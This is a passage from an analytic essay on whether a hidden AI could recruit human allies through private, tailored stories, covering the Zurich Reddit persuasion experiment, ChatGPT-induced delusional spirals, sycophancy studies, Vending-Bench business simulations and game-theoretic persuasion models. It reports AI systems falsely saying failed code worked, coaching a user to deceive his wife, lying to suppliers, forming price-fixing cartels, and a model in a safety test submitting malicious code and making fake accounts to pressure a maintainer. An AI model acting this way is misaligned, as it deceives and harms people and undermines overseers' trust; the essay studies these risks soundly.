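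Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use systems that persuade people better than expert humans do in experiments, yet there is still no evidence of such persuasion working outside them. This is a serious argument against alarm about mass persuasion, because a technology that swung elections ought to leave some trace in them. The argument is weaker for the private recruitment of a few people, which would leave hardly any public trace if it succeeded.

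### The unannounced test on Reddit

The best-known test outside a survey took place without its subjects' knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write about 1,780 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The comments came from 34 accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments the researchers released.

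The researchers compared three kinds of comment. Some were generic replies to the post. Others drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation, which an AI inferred from their earlier writing on Reddit. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had succeeded on the forum before.

The AI also made up personal histories. The forum's moderators found comments from accounts posing as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. These stories were tailored in a fairly strict sense, because the AI wrote each one to persuade a particular poster. But anyone on the forum could read them, or click on an account to see what other identities the AI had used there.

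The researchers report that no user ever raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments. This does not show that nobody suspected it, since the forum discourages members from accusing one another of bad faith, and a reader who suspected AI may have just moved on. Still, the comments were public for four months on a forum whose members like finding holes in arguments, and nobody exposed the accounts by comparing them. Even a reader who had caught one account in a lie would have had no obvious way to identify the other 33.

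The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the users on 26 April. We cannot count on a hidden principal with worse intentions to disclose its activity. The episode shows that invented people could argue on a busy forum for months without any public challenge. It does not show how long they could have continued, because the experiment ended while they were still unchallenged.

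Users and moderators were justifiably furious. Nobody had consented to take part, and the researchers had knowingly broken the forum's rule that AI-written comments be disclosed. They had built profiles of strangers from their old posts, and had let an AI pose as a survivor of sexual violence to win arguments with people who may have been survivors themselves. The researchers apologized for the distress but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

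The researchers' defence was partly right. People who know they are in an experiment may be more guarded or more obliging than people who do not, and a test on willing participants cannot fully rule this out. But the defence does not justify the invented trauma, because the researchers could have had the AI argue without an invented biography and still learned how well it argued. After the protests, they decided not to publish their results.

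Their draft had reported that the AI was between three and six times as successful as the forum's human users at earning "deltas", which posters award to comments that change their views. There are several reasons not to take this ratio at face value. People come to this forum to have their views challenged, which makes them unusually easy to persuade. Deltas are easy to give, and posters may award them for clever or courteous replies without any lasting change of mind. The human figure is an average over everyone who comments, including people who write one careless line, and the researchers did not randomly assign the posts that people answered. The most serious problem for judging the force of the AI's arguments is that some of its comments included false personal testimony. When the AI persuaded a poster while posing as a male rape survivor, one cannot tell how much was due to its arguments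 and how much to the invented experience.

Comparing the AI's own comments with each other avoids some of these problems, and the result agrees with the larger of the two studies on tailoring. In the draft, comments tailored to the poster's personal traits earned deltas about 18 percent of the time, and generic comments about 17 percent. Tailoring barely helped the AI, even though it could read years of the posters' opinions.

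Any advantage private stories have over a public cause, then, probably comes more from their secrecy and flexibility than from their persuasive force. A private story about the nests can serve the shipowner even if it moves the birdwatcher no more than a poster would, because the fisherman never hears it.

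## ChatGPT users who each believed they had a secret mission

None of these experimenters let a chatbot talk privately with one person for weeks and build a story around him, then watched what he did. Something similar happened in 2025, when a number of people came to believe, after long private conversations with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, that they had made a world-changing discovery or had to protect a sentient machine. Some of them acted on these beliefs. Nobody has shown that a person or an AI planned this. Jared Moore, a Stanford University computer scientist who has studied the transcripts, blames it less on "the evil AI" than on models that are too ready to defer to their users, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026).

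There was therefore no person or group secretly behind the stories to expose. The episodes are still a test of private stories, because each person heard one that nobody else had heard, from a source he trusted, and it gave him something to do. The closest thing to exposure was learning that the same product was telling other people much the same thing. Whether any of these people were ill is a question for their doctors, who have not always agreed.

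### Brooks and the broken code

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and advice during his divorce. In May 2025 his eight-year-old son showed him a video about the digits of pi, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The New York Times' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, which draws on his full chat history, reports that he spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over the next 21 days. When he said physicists seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within hours it was calling his vague idea about mathematics and time revolutionary.

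The story fitted Brooks closely, partly because he supplied much of the material. When he objected that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world. He had been forced to give up his business during the divorce, and ChatGPT suggested commercial uses for the new mathematics, with jobs for his best friends. These friends had long joked that he would get rich and hire a British butler named Lawrence, so he named the chatbot Lawrence.

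ChatGPT then told Brooks that the mathematics had cracked the encryption that protects payments and private messages. It had written real programs to attempt this, and when they made little progress, it falsely told him they had worked. Brooks did not know enough to recognize that this was false. Since such a discovery would put everyone's security at risk, ChatGPT told him to warn people. He sent messages that ChatGPT had drafted to security professionals and the US National Security Agency, and telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

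Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. He also told his friends, who could have challenged his private story, but several of them came to believe it too. His best friend, Louis, answered an early screenshot with "You might be onto something!" The friends were hearing the same story from the same source, so they had no other account to compare it with.

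The only reply to Brooks's warnings came from a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others had not answered because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. This explanation made the silence, which was the best evidence against the story, seem to support it. It also gave Brooks a reason to stop talking to other people, and he texted Louis, "Don't mention it to anyone."

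But the continued silence bothered Brooks. When ChatGPT kept insisting that the work was sound, he described it to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. Gemini said the chance that it was true was close to zero. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that none of it was real.

Gemini identified the story as false when Brooks described all of it in a first message. It helped him because it had taken no part in building the story, not simply because it was the more sensible model. When the newspaper's reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude part of the conversation and asked them to continue it, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had.

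### James and the computer in the basement

While Brooks was working on his formula, James, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology, was discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT. James is his middle name, the only name he gives reporters. Hadas Gold's CNN article *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* describes how ChatGPT surprised him by remembering earlier conversations. James did not know that OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory, and he took this as a sign of sentience. He decided to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI by moving it to a computer in his basement.

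He spent $900 on equipment, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). ChatGPT advised him on what to buy and coached him through the commands to type. He thought OpenAI would shut the chatbot down if the company found out about the plan, so he treated it as "a top secret mission between me and the bot", although all his messages went through OpenAI's service.

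James told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, a lie he had thought of himself. ChatGPT praised it as "disarming" and added that "it buys us time". A hidden principal would want to coach an ally in much the same way, but James now believes that one of his earlier conversations had led the chatbot to role-play without his realizing it.

Through conversations with ChatGPT, an AI enthusiast came to believe that his mission was to free a machine, and a recruiter with entrepreneurial ambitions came to believe that his was to sell an invention and warn officials. Each man would probably have found the other's mission much less appealing than his own.

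In August 2025, after nine weeks, James still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he read the *Times* article about Brooks. He told NPR that he was only a few paragraphs in when he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." He had already bought and set up the computer. When he sent the article to his friends, they replied with sympathy. They had known he was excited about an AI project, but not what he thought it was for.

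### Why the likeness mattered

The two men's stories did not contradict each other. Brooks also believed that ChatGPT was sentient, but his mission concerned encryption, and its failure proved nothing about a machine in a basement in New York. James seems to have recognized the pattern of the conversations, in which a chatbot praised a man for weeks and gave him a very important mission.

These stories depend on the listener believing he is special. A man may believe that a chatbot has chosen him for a great task, but that becomes much harder once he learns it told a stranger he was chosen for a different one. Both tasks could be real, but it is far more likely that the chatbot tells many people they have been chosen.

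Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, reasoned this way when he saw Brooks interviewed on CNN. He had spent six months believing that he and ChatGPT were training all language models to feel empathy, and ChatGPT had told him that he was the only person qualified to make these discoveries. Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* quotes him as asking "what are the odds?" when he heard that ChatGPT had made such similar claims to Brooks.

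The two crowds in Houston learned nothing from each other because they expected their opponents to disagree with them. But people don't expect a stranger with a different obsession to have had the same strange experience, so the similarity stands out. The common source was also easy to identify, because James and Nicholls knew they had been talking to ChatGPT and the reports about Brooks named it.

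### The support group

Brooks had posted about his experience on Reddit, which is how the *Times* found him. He began chatting there with a handful of others, including Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach. Brisson's relative had spent three weeks in hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, and Brisson had been searching Reddit for similar accounts. He wrote to about 25 people in his first week. About ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalizations. The group they formed, the Human Line, had about 200 members when NPR reported on it. Early on, members spent much of their time studying transcripts and learning how language models work.

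Newcomers still compare stories when they join. The moderators ask each newcomer to write an introduction, and have found that people who read the other introductions soon see that their own story is one among many. Some members read for days without posting. Brooks told Dupré that people find it helpful to hear how much their experiences have in common.

The group works best for people who have already begun to doubt. At first, some who still believed got in and posted long messages, often written by AI, arguing that their discoveries were real. The moderators now interview applicants by video call. Brooks finds spiritual beliefs harder to shift than scientific ones, because nobody can check them as a mathematician can check a formula. He also says that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he gets one from someone who knows Brooks's story but insists that Brooks was never deluded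 and had been onto something.

Journalists also compared the stories. According to the Online Journalism Awards, *Wall Street Journal* reporters collected ChatGPT conversations that search engines had indexed and found a disturbing pattern in them. The BBC spoke to 14 people in six countries who had used a wide range of models, and found that each had joined the AI in some kind of quest. Because the similarity extends beyond ChatGPT, it is less useful for identifying any one source.

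### What 19 sets of transcripts have in common

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 users' conversations. They found these users through the Human Line and a survey of people who thought a chatbot had harmed them. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. One of the 19 had died by suicide.

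The researchers read samples of the messages and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might do, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. They then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, check every message against the codes. To test the model's accuracy, seven of the researchers labelled 560 messages, with three judging each one. The model agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time, but it tended to overcount. In the 280 of these messages that the researchers had picked at random, the model found the behaviour in question 49 times, while the researchers found it 25 times.

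By the model's count, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of theirs. Two users account for nearly half of the messages, so these percentages depend heavily on those two.

According to the summaries of individual users, one believed they had found a way to travel faster than light, another believed they could communicate by telepathy, and another tried to create a church. One fell in love with a character from a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot. Nine of the 19 had pseudoscientific theories, and two felt they had to report their discoveries to authorities, as Brooks did.

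These stories differed from user to user, but the chatbots developed them in similar ways. Moore and colleagues often saw a chatbot rephrase and extend something the user had said, then tell the user that they were unique and that the idea had enormous implications. This explains how a chatbot can produce a tailored story without any plan. The user provides the subject, and the model develops it in much the same way for everyone. An AI that deliberately recruited thousands of people would have to vary how it talked to them as well as its stories, or two allies who compared their conversations might notice the similarity.

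The study cannot show how common such episodes are, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm. They acknowledge that these experiences may be rare and that many of the behaviours they coded also occur in harmless conversations. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so its figures cannot show whether the flattery caused the harm. Conversations lasted more than 50 percent longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, but a user who is already absorbed may both invite such claims and keep talking.

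Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81 percent were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude slowed the simulated conversation down, while Gemini and xAI's chatbot Grok encouraged the delusions. But Brisson told AFP that new cases were still emerging despite OpenAI's changes.

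### How people left, and why some would not listen

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people for *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), all from an online community for those who had been through such interactions. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to developing complex projects or sweeping theories with the chatbot. It sometimes became an "intellectual authority" for them, according to the researchers' summary, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026). Some publicized their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents.

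Participants described "the break" in plain terms, such as "I was just wrong". One recalled starting to do things that had nothing to do with technology. Even after giving up the belief, one participant refused to stop using chatbots because the tools made them so productive, and another tried to get the chatbot to help analyze what had happened.

Participants also described rejecting the concerns of people around them, including relatives. A worried relative may not have read the conversations and can often say only that the whole thing sounds wrong, while the chatbot can answer any objection at once and at length. One user in the Stanford transcripts confronted the chatbot with articles and with accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something that others had "worked very hard to suppress".

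Pride makes it harder still. Brisson told Dupré that people don't want to admit that someone has manipulated them. They may also lose something they value if they give up the belief. A Human Line moderator who calls himself Dex lost his marriage after his wife began communicating with what she believed were spirits in ChatGPT, and he never found anything that would change her mind. He has learned from other members that people in her position feel important and "intimately heard".

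James's wife had no chance to talk him out of his mission because she thought he was making a smart speaker. Brooks succeeded, though he had never met James. He could describe the experience firsthand, and James could agree with him without losing an argument.

Other people recover without comparing stories. The Pulitzer Center describes a Grok user named Jim who found an article about the Human Line only after he had recovered. Even people who know a chatbot has misled them may stay attached to it. One user in the Stanford study told a chatbot that it might not have known it was lying, and that a true friend would not leave after one fight.

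### Personas that users spread in public

Many other users shared their beliefs openly. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. She found that from about April 2025 many users were announcing that their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona, a character with its own name and personality. They posted their personas' manifestos, campaigned for AI rights, and circulated "seeds", prompts intended to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. The personas wrote at great length about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, and Gizmodo notes that users of different companies' chatbots kept encountering the same themes.

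These users could see one another's stories every day, but the similarity did not affect them as it had affected James. Some were upset to find insights they thought were theirs on other people's pages, and concluded that someone had leaked or stolen them. Those who believed that AIs everywhere were waking up welcomed other awakened personas, because similar stories support a belief in a movement, even though they undermine a person's belief that they alone were chosen.

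In effect, they had turned their private stories back into a public cause, with fellow believers who could vouch for it and act together. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned for its return and got it back within days, though many may just have liked the model.

Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic because they spread while reinforcing their users' false beliefs, but thinks they are probably not malicious, usually. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the essay describes the personas' writings closely but says little about what the users believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble has a good reason to post on its behalf, and the commenter considered this misguided altruism. Lopez replied that the chatbots had also inflated users' sense of their own importance, and that a parasite's host may be willing. The commenter had a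 good point, because only the users' beliefs explain why the same kind of likeness ended James's mission but encouraged theirs.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, also uses the comparison with parasites, but identifies the parasite as the pattern of ideas that passes between people and models. On this view, the persona is a symptom, and the pattern could spread aggressively even if every persona were sincerely kind and none had a plan.

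Lopez believes the main themes arose independently in most cases, which would make the similarity between personas more striking. But in the few transcripts she found, the user had often started with a seed from somewhere else, so some of the similarity came from copying.

### The stories that never surfaced

We know about all these cases because somebody talked or posted. If James had not read the newspaper that day, the only traces might have been a computer in the basement, his wife's mistaken belief about what it was, and a chat log that nobody had a reason to open.

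By May 2026 the Human Line had collected 414 cases from 31 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 out of 800 million. This estimate doesn't count people with secret missions. Some of the 560,000 may have been unwell before they used a chatbot, and a person can hold a false belief without showing such signs. But the known cases could easily be a small fraction of the total.

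They probably also exaggerate how often people stop believing because they see that others have similar stories. People find the Human Line through press reports and posts about it, so its members are disproportionately people who were helped by such accounts. Those who recovered alone, like Jim, have less reason to join, and those who still believe mostly stay away.

The stories that surfaced were also unusually conspicuous. Brooks was skipping meals and calling a government agency, and ChatGPT had urged him to contact the authorities, which no competent hidden principal would want. An AI working for the shipowner would tell the birdwatcher that the harbour threatens the nests and suggest that he write to the council. He would have no reason to hide this from his wife or look for a support group. If he met another birdwatcher who had received the same advice, he would probably think this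 showed the advice was good.

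## What current AI models tell different people

The chatbots that sent Allan Brooks and James on their missions told each man what suited him, though nobody had planned it. In a milder case, the same chatbot may tell each person in an ordinary quarrel that they did nothing wrong if the two describe it in separate conversations.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for it with posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. They then gave both versions to a model separately and told it to answer only whether the writer was at fault. A consistent model would clear one writer and blame the other, so they counted how often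 the model cleared both.

In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the retold version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid during an argument about birth control. GPT-4o told both women that they were not at fault. Google's Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

In the 2025 test, the 11 models cleared both sides in 48 percent of pairs on average. The rates ranged from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for a small Llama model from Meta. When the models could answer at length, they emotionally validated both sides in 60 percent of pairs and accepted both sides' framing of the events in 76 percent.

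Two people in a quarrel can both be blameless, so clearing both is not always a contradiction. In these quarrels, though, the forum had blamed one party, and the retold version gave that party's side. The retelling is a bigger problem. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52 percent of the retold posts had lost important details. If GPT-4o left out the insult, a model that cleared the mother would be right about the version it read. Counting only the faithful retellings lowered the rate of contradictions by 13 percentage points, but many remained.

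But real mothers also leave out insults. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel give their own version of it, so a chatbot that judged each account fairly, without flattering anyone, might still contradict itself by backing both sides.

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 200 posts from the forum twice, with the wording unchanged, first as a story about someone else and then as the user's own message. Models that had blamed the narrator in the first case withheld that verdict from the user 28 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the model. In one post, a juror recognizes the defendant as someone he disliked in college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury to convict. When the post was presented as another person's story, a model called this highly unethical. When it was presented as the user's own, the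 model told him that it must have been a surprising experience and added mildly that jurors should be impartial. When the model was also told that he had been feeling sad, it called it understandable that he might feel some satisfaction.

The wording may explain part of this gap, because the researchers asked for an evaluation only in the first case. But the facts were identical, so missing details cannot explain the gap.

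### Newer models and public websites

Newer models have not clearly improved. In May 2026, Klem and Peters gave 1,000 of the two-sided pairs to four models, using both the developer interface and the public website for each. They published the results that November in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. The table compares their results with the 2025 rates for earlier models from the same companies.

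| Company | Earlier model, 2025 | Newer model, developer interface | Newer model, public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 15% | Gemini 3 Flash, 11% | 21% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22% | 38% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 22% | ChatGPT-5.3, 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides more often on their public websites, which is where a quarrelling family would use them. Companies add instructions to the public versions, often to make them warmer, but Klem and Peters could not tell which feature caused the difference. DeepSeek cleared both sides less often on its website, and they suggest this may partly reflect the value Chinese culture places on harmony. That explanation seems weak, since DeepSeek also built the version that cleared both sides 82 percent of the time.

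The contradictions were fairly stable. Klem and Peters submitted every question to the websites three times, and 91 percent of the pairs had the same outcome each time.

Another November paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), reports even higher rates for three small models whose makers publish most of their training data. SmolLM3 cleared both sides in 60.5 percent of pairs, OLMo 3 in 87.5 percent and Tülu 3 in 99.7 percent. But Tülu 3 says "not at fault" to nearly everyone, including 99 percent of the people the forum had condemned. It contradicts itself about a quarrel because it gives both sides the same answer, so its high rate is little evidence of tailoring.

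Nobody seems to have intended this. Researchers usually attribute it to the training stage in which developers teach a model to give answers that people prefer, and Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred answers were more validating. But Yang and colleagues found that their models had mostly learned the behavior before that stage, from example conversations. If the same is true of larger models, developers could not remove it just by no longer rewarding answers that flatter users.

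### What the two sides would learn by comparing

The mother and daughter could compare their answers by showing each other their phones. Nobody could do this in the experiments, because the researchers wrote to the models on behalf of both sides. Cheng and colleagues point out that a friend advising on a conflict may have to consider how the advice affects everyone involved. A friend who privately told each woman that she was right would also risk being found out when the two women talked.

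If the two women did compare what the chatbot told them, they would probably conclude, correctly, that it flatters people, but they would probably conclude the same if it were scheming. Even if a scheming AI always told both sides of a quarrel that they were right, catching the chatbot doing so once should multiply the odds that it is scheming by only about 2.2 (1/0.45), because ChatGPT did this in 45 percent of these quarrels without any scheme. Someone who had put the odds at one in a thousand should now put them at about one in 450.

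A pattern across conversations would be better evidence. If an AI told the birdwatcher and the fisherman incompatible stories that both worked against the harbour, flattery would explain the contradiction, since it gives each person what he wants to hear. It would not explain why both men ended up helping the same shipowner. Finding such a pattern would require collecting many conversations and checking what they had in common.

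### Lying to suppliers

Models also tell people false things to get something from them. The research group Epoch AI describes Vending-Bench 2, created by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, as a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. The model starts with $500, exchanges thousands of messages, and has instructions to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance.

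Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought "exclusively from you". According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Claude had been ordering from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. The lie helped it get a 40 percent price cut. The magazine Inc. quotes another email in which Claude said other distributors were offering chips for $0.50 to $0.80 a unit. Andon Labs found that Claude had made these prices up.

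Later models varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports finding no case of Claude Opus 4.8 deceiving anyone in this way, though the model did fix prices with its rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes a partial return to the old behaviour. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting a lower price. In July, Claude Opus 5 also invented quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

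A supplier could have checked Opus 4.6's claim of loyalty by asking other suppliers whether they also sold to it. But the suppliers were played by AI models, and there is no sign that any of them asked. The invented quotes would have been harder to check, because Opus 4.6 did not name the distributors it said had given them.

Andon Labs could catch these lies because it could compare the emails with the simulation's data on orders and prices, and read the reasoning the models wrote before they acted. A real supplier would have seen only the email it received. Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and illegal, even in a simulation, but it later wrote in its reasoning that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

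In these examples, the lie contradicts the model's actions or the facts, not a story it told someone else. Opus 4.6 had to convince the supplier that it was an exclusive customer, but it didn't have to tell the others anything about exclusivity. A buyer can gain a lot from private lies before it has to tell two people contradictory stories.

One of Fable 5's plans came closer to recruiting an ally for a hidden purpose. It planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier, "locking him into a dependent relationship", as it put it in its private reasoning, so that it could eventually dictate his prices. The competitor would have seen only a convenient source of stock. The plan would have worked like a cover cause with a single follower, since each order would have served both his own business and Fable 5's aim.

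### Truces among rivals

The competitors were in Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent version, in which several models each run a vending machine at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. In July 2026 the contestants were Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they wrote under pseudonyms. According to TechFeed, they knew their rivals were AIs but not which ones.

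All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Andon Labs says that Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so Sol could expect to take most of its rivals' sales by giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin.

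TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts do not show which model was least reliable, because a model that agrees to more truces has more to break. Opus 5 also recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products anyway.

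Some models colluded less. In five earlier Arena runs, Fable 5 started every price-fixing agreement, Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

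Unlike the suppliers, the rivals could easily have compared messages, since they could all write to one another. They also had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. But they could detect a broken truce without comparing emails, because everyone in it had agreed to the same price and could notice when someone charged less. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrote to a rival that had cut its prices, asked it to restore them, and warned that it would be the first to run out of money in a price war. No two rivals exposed any of the lies described here by comparing what a third had told them.

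A truce is therefore more like the Comintern's public causes than a private story, because all the partners know what the others agreed to and can tell from the price when one of them has broken the agreement.

The reporting tool may have had some effect. Opus 4.8 considered in its reasoning whether someone might report it for collusion, decided the rules did not clearly forbid collusion, and raised its drink prices by about a third. Another time, it declined to collude because doing so was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs thought it held back because it feared the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

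Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids only the wrongs that others could easily detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. If this is right, such a model would be hard to catch by its lies. But insurance fraud is a crime with a familiar name, and the model may have learned to refuse it for that reason alone.

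### Whether the lies paid, and what they prove

Dishonest models did not reliably win. Fable 5 finished its Arena runs behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never joined a cartel. In the July round, TechFeed reports that Sol came first with about $7,400, while Opus 5 came second with about $7,000 despite its 11 broken truces. Kimi K3 made about $3,200.

Lies to suppliers may have been more profitable. Opus 4.8, which told suppliers no lies that Andon Labs could find, accepted prices about twice as high as those its predecessor Opus 4.7 negotiated. Some of the difference came from poor business judgment, though, since Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and paid more than $9,000 in one run for a fraudulent supplier's "membership".

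All of this happened in simulations where the models were told to maximize profit and some of the suppliers were themselves dishonest. The models often realized that the people they dealt with weren't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were part of the simulation. A model that bluffs in such a setting may think it is playing a game, and might be honest with a real supplier. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just presented Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model that seldom deceives in general may still do so when it has rivals and a profit target.

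### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains it. The excuse that nobody was real does not apply here. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute says that no harm resulted.

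The fake accounts were the kind of invented witnesses that Schroeder and colleagues had warned about. Comparing their messages might not have helped the maintainer much, because messages written for the same goal need not contradict each other. He would have needed some sign that the accounts had a common source, as Facebook did with the Russian pages.

As in the Reddit experiment, the disclosure came from the people running the test, here in October, about three months after the event.

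When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unconnected person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the same model often said that an attack would be harmful. This inconsistency is more troubling than telling both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, because someone who relied on the model's answer would have badly misjudged what it would do. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much better they would behave outside one.

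Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but it was a brief campaign against one person. There is no evidence so far of an AI keeping a lasting network of human allies, each with a separate reason to help. The maintainer was a target rather than an ally, and the suppliers and rivals in the vending tests were other AI models.

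## Two small models of private stories

Two small models help assess whether an AI could hold a network of human allies together. The first, a model of a vote, shows how much a hidden principal can gain by speaking to people privately, and how much it loses if they compare what they heard. The second counts the pairs of allies who could talk to each other, which gives a rough idea of how soon they might compare stories.

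### Three councillors and a shipowner

The voting model comes from the economics of persuading people who know someone is trying to persuade them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out when a sender can benefit from persuading a single receiver. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, studied a sender who wants a group to adopt a product and can message each member privately. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) sets out the order of events. The sender first commits to a rule for what to say in each situation. Chance then determines the situation, the messages go out, and each receiver revises his beliefs and acts.

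Suppose three councillors are to vote on a measure that would block the harbour. The shipowner wants it to pass whether or not it is good for the town. Each councillor initially sees a 1/3 chance that it is good, and will vote for it only if he is at least half sure. The shipowner has ordered a study to find out whether the measure is good. Before he sees the results, he has to tell the councillors how often he will recommend a good measure and how often a bad one.

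If he always told the truth, the measure would pass 1/3 of the time. He can raise that share by also recommending some bad measures. Suppose there are six such votes, two on good measures and four on bad ones. If he publicly recommends both good measures and two of the bad ones, half of what he recommends is good, which is just enough to persuade the councillors. The measure then passes in four votes out of six, or 2/3 of the time. He cannot do better than this, because if he recommended more bad measures, the councillors would be less than half sure that a recommended measure was good and would ignore him.

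With private messages, the shipowner can raise his chance of winning the vote to 5/6. When the measure is good, he recommends it to all three councillors. When it is bad, he can still give each councillor a false recommendation only half the time, or that councillor will stop believing him. He can therefore give an average of 1.5 false recommendations per bad measure. He needs two councillors to pass a measure, so he can pass at most 3/4 of the bad ones (1.5/2).

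He can reach this limit by recommending a bad measure to two randomly chosen councillors 3/4 of the time, while telling the third the truth. The rest of the time he tells all three the truth. Each councillor is in the chosen pair 2/3 of the time, so each hears a false recommendation for 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of bad measures, as required. Overall, the measure passes with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) = 5/6.

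The shipowner persuades an average of two councillors to vote for the measure whether he speaks publicly or privately. But he wins the votes on bad measures by three to nil when he speaks publicly, which wastes a vote, and by two to one when he speaks privately. If he instead wanted three separate favours, each worth the same to him, speaking privately to these councillors would gain him nothing, because the average is the same. It would help if one of them were easier to convince than the others, because he could then mislead that one more often without making the others more suspicious.

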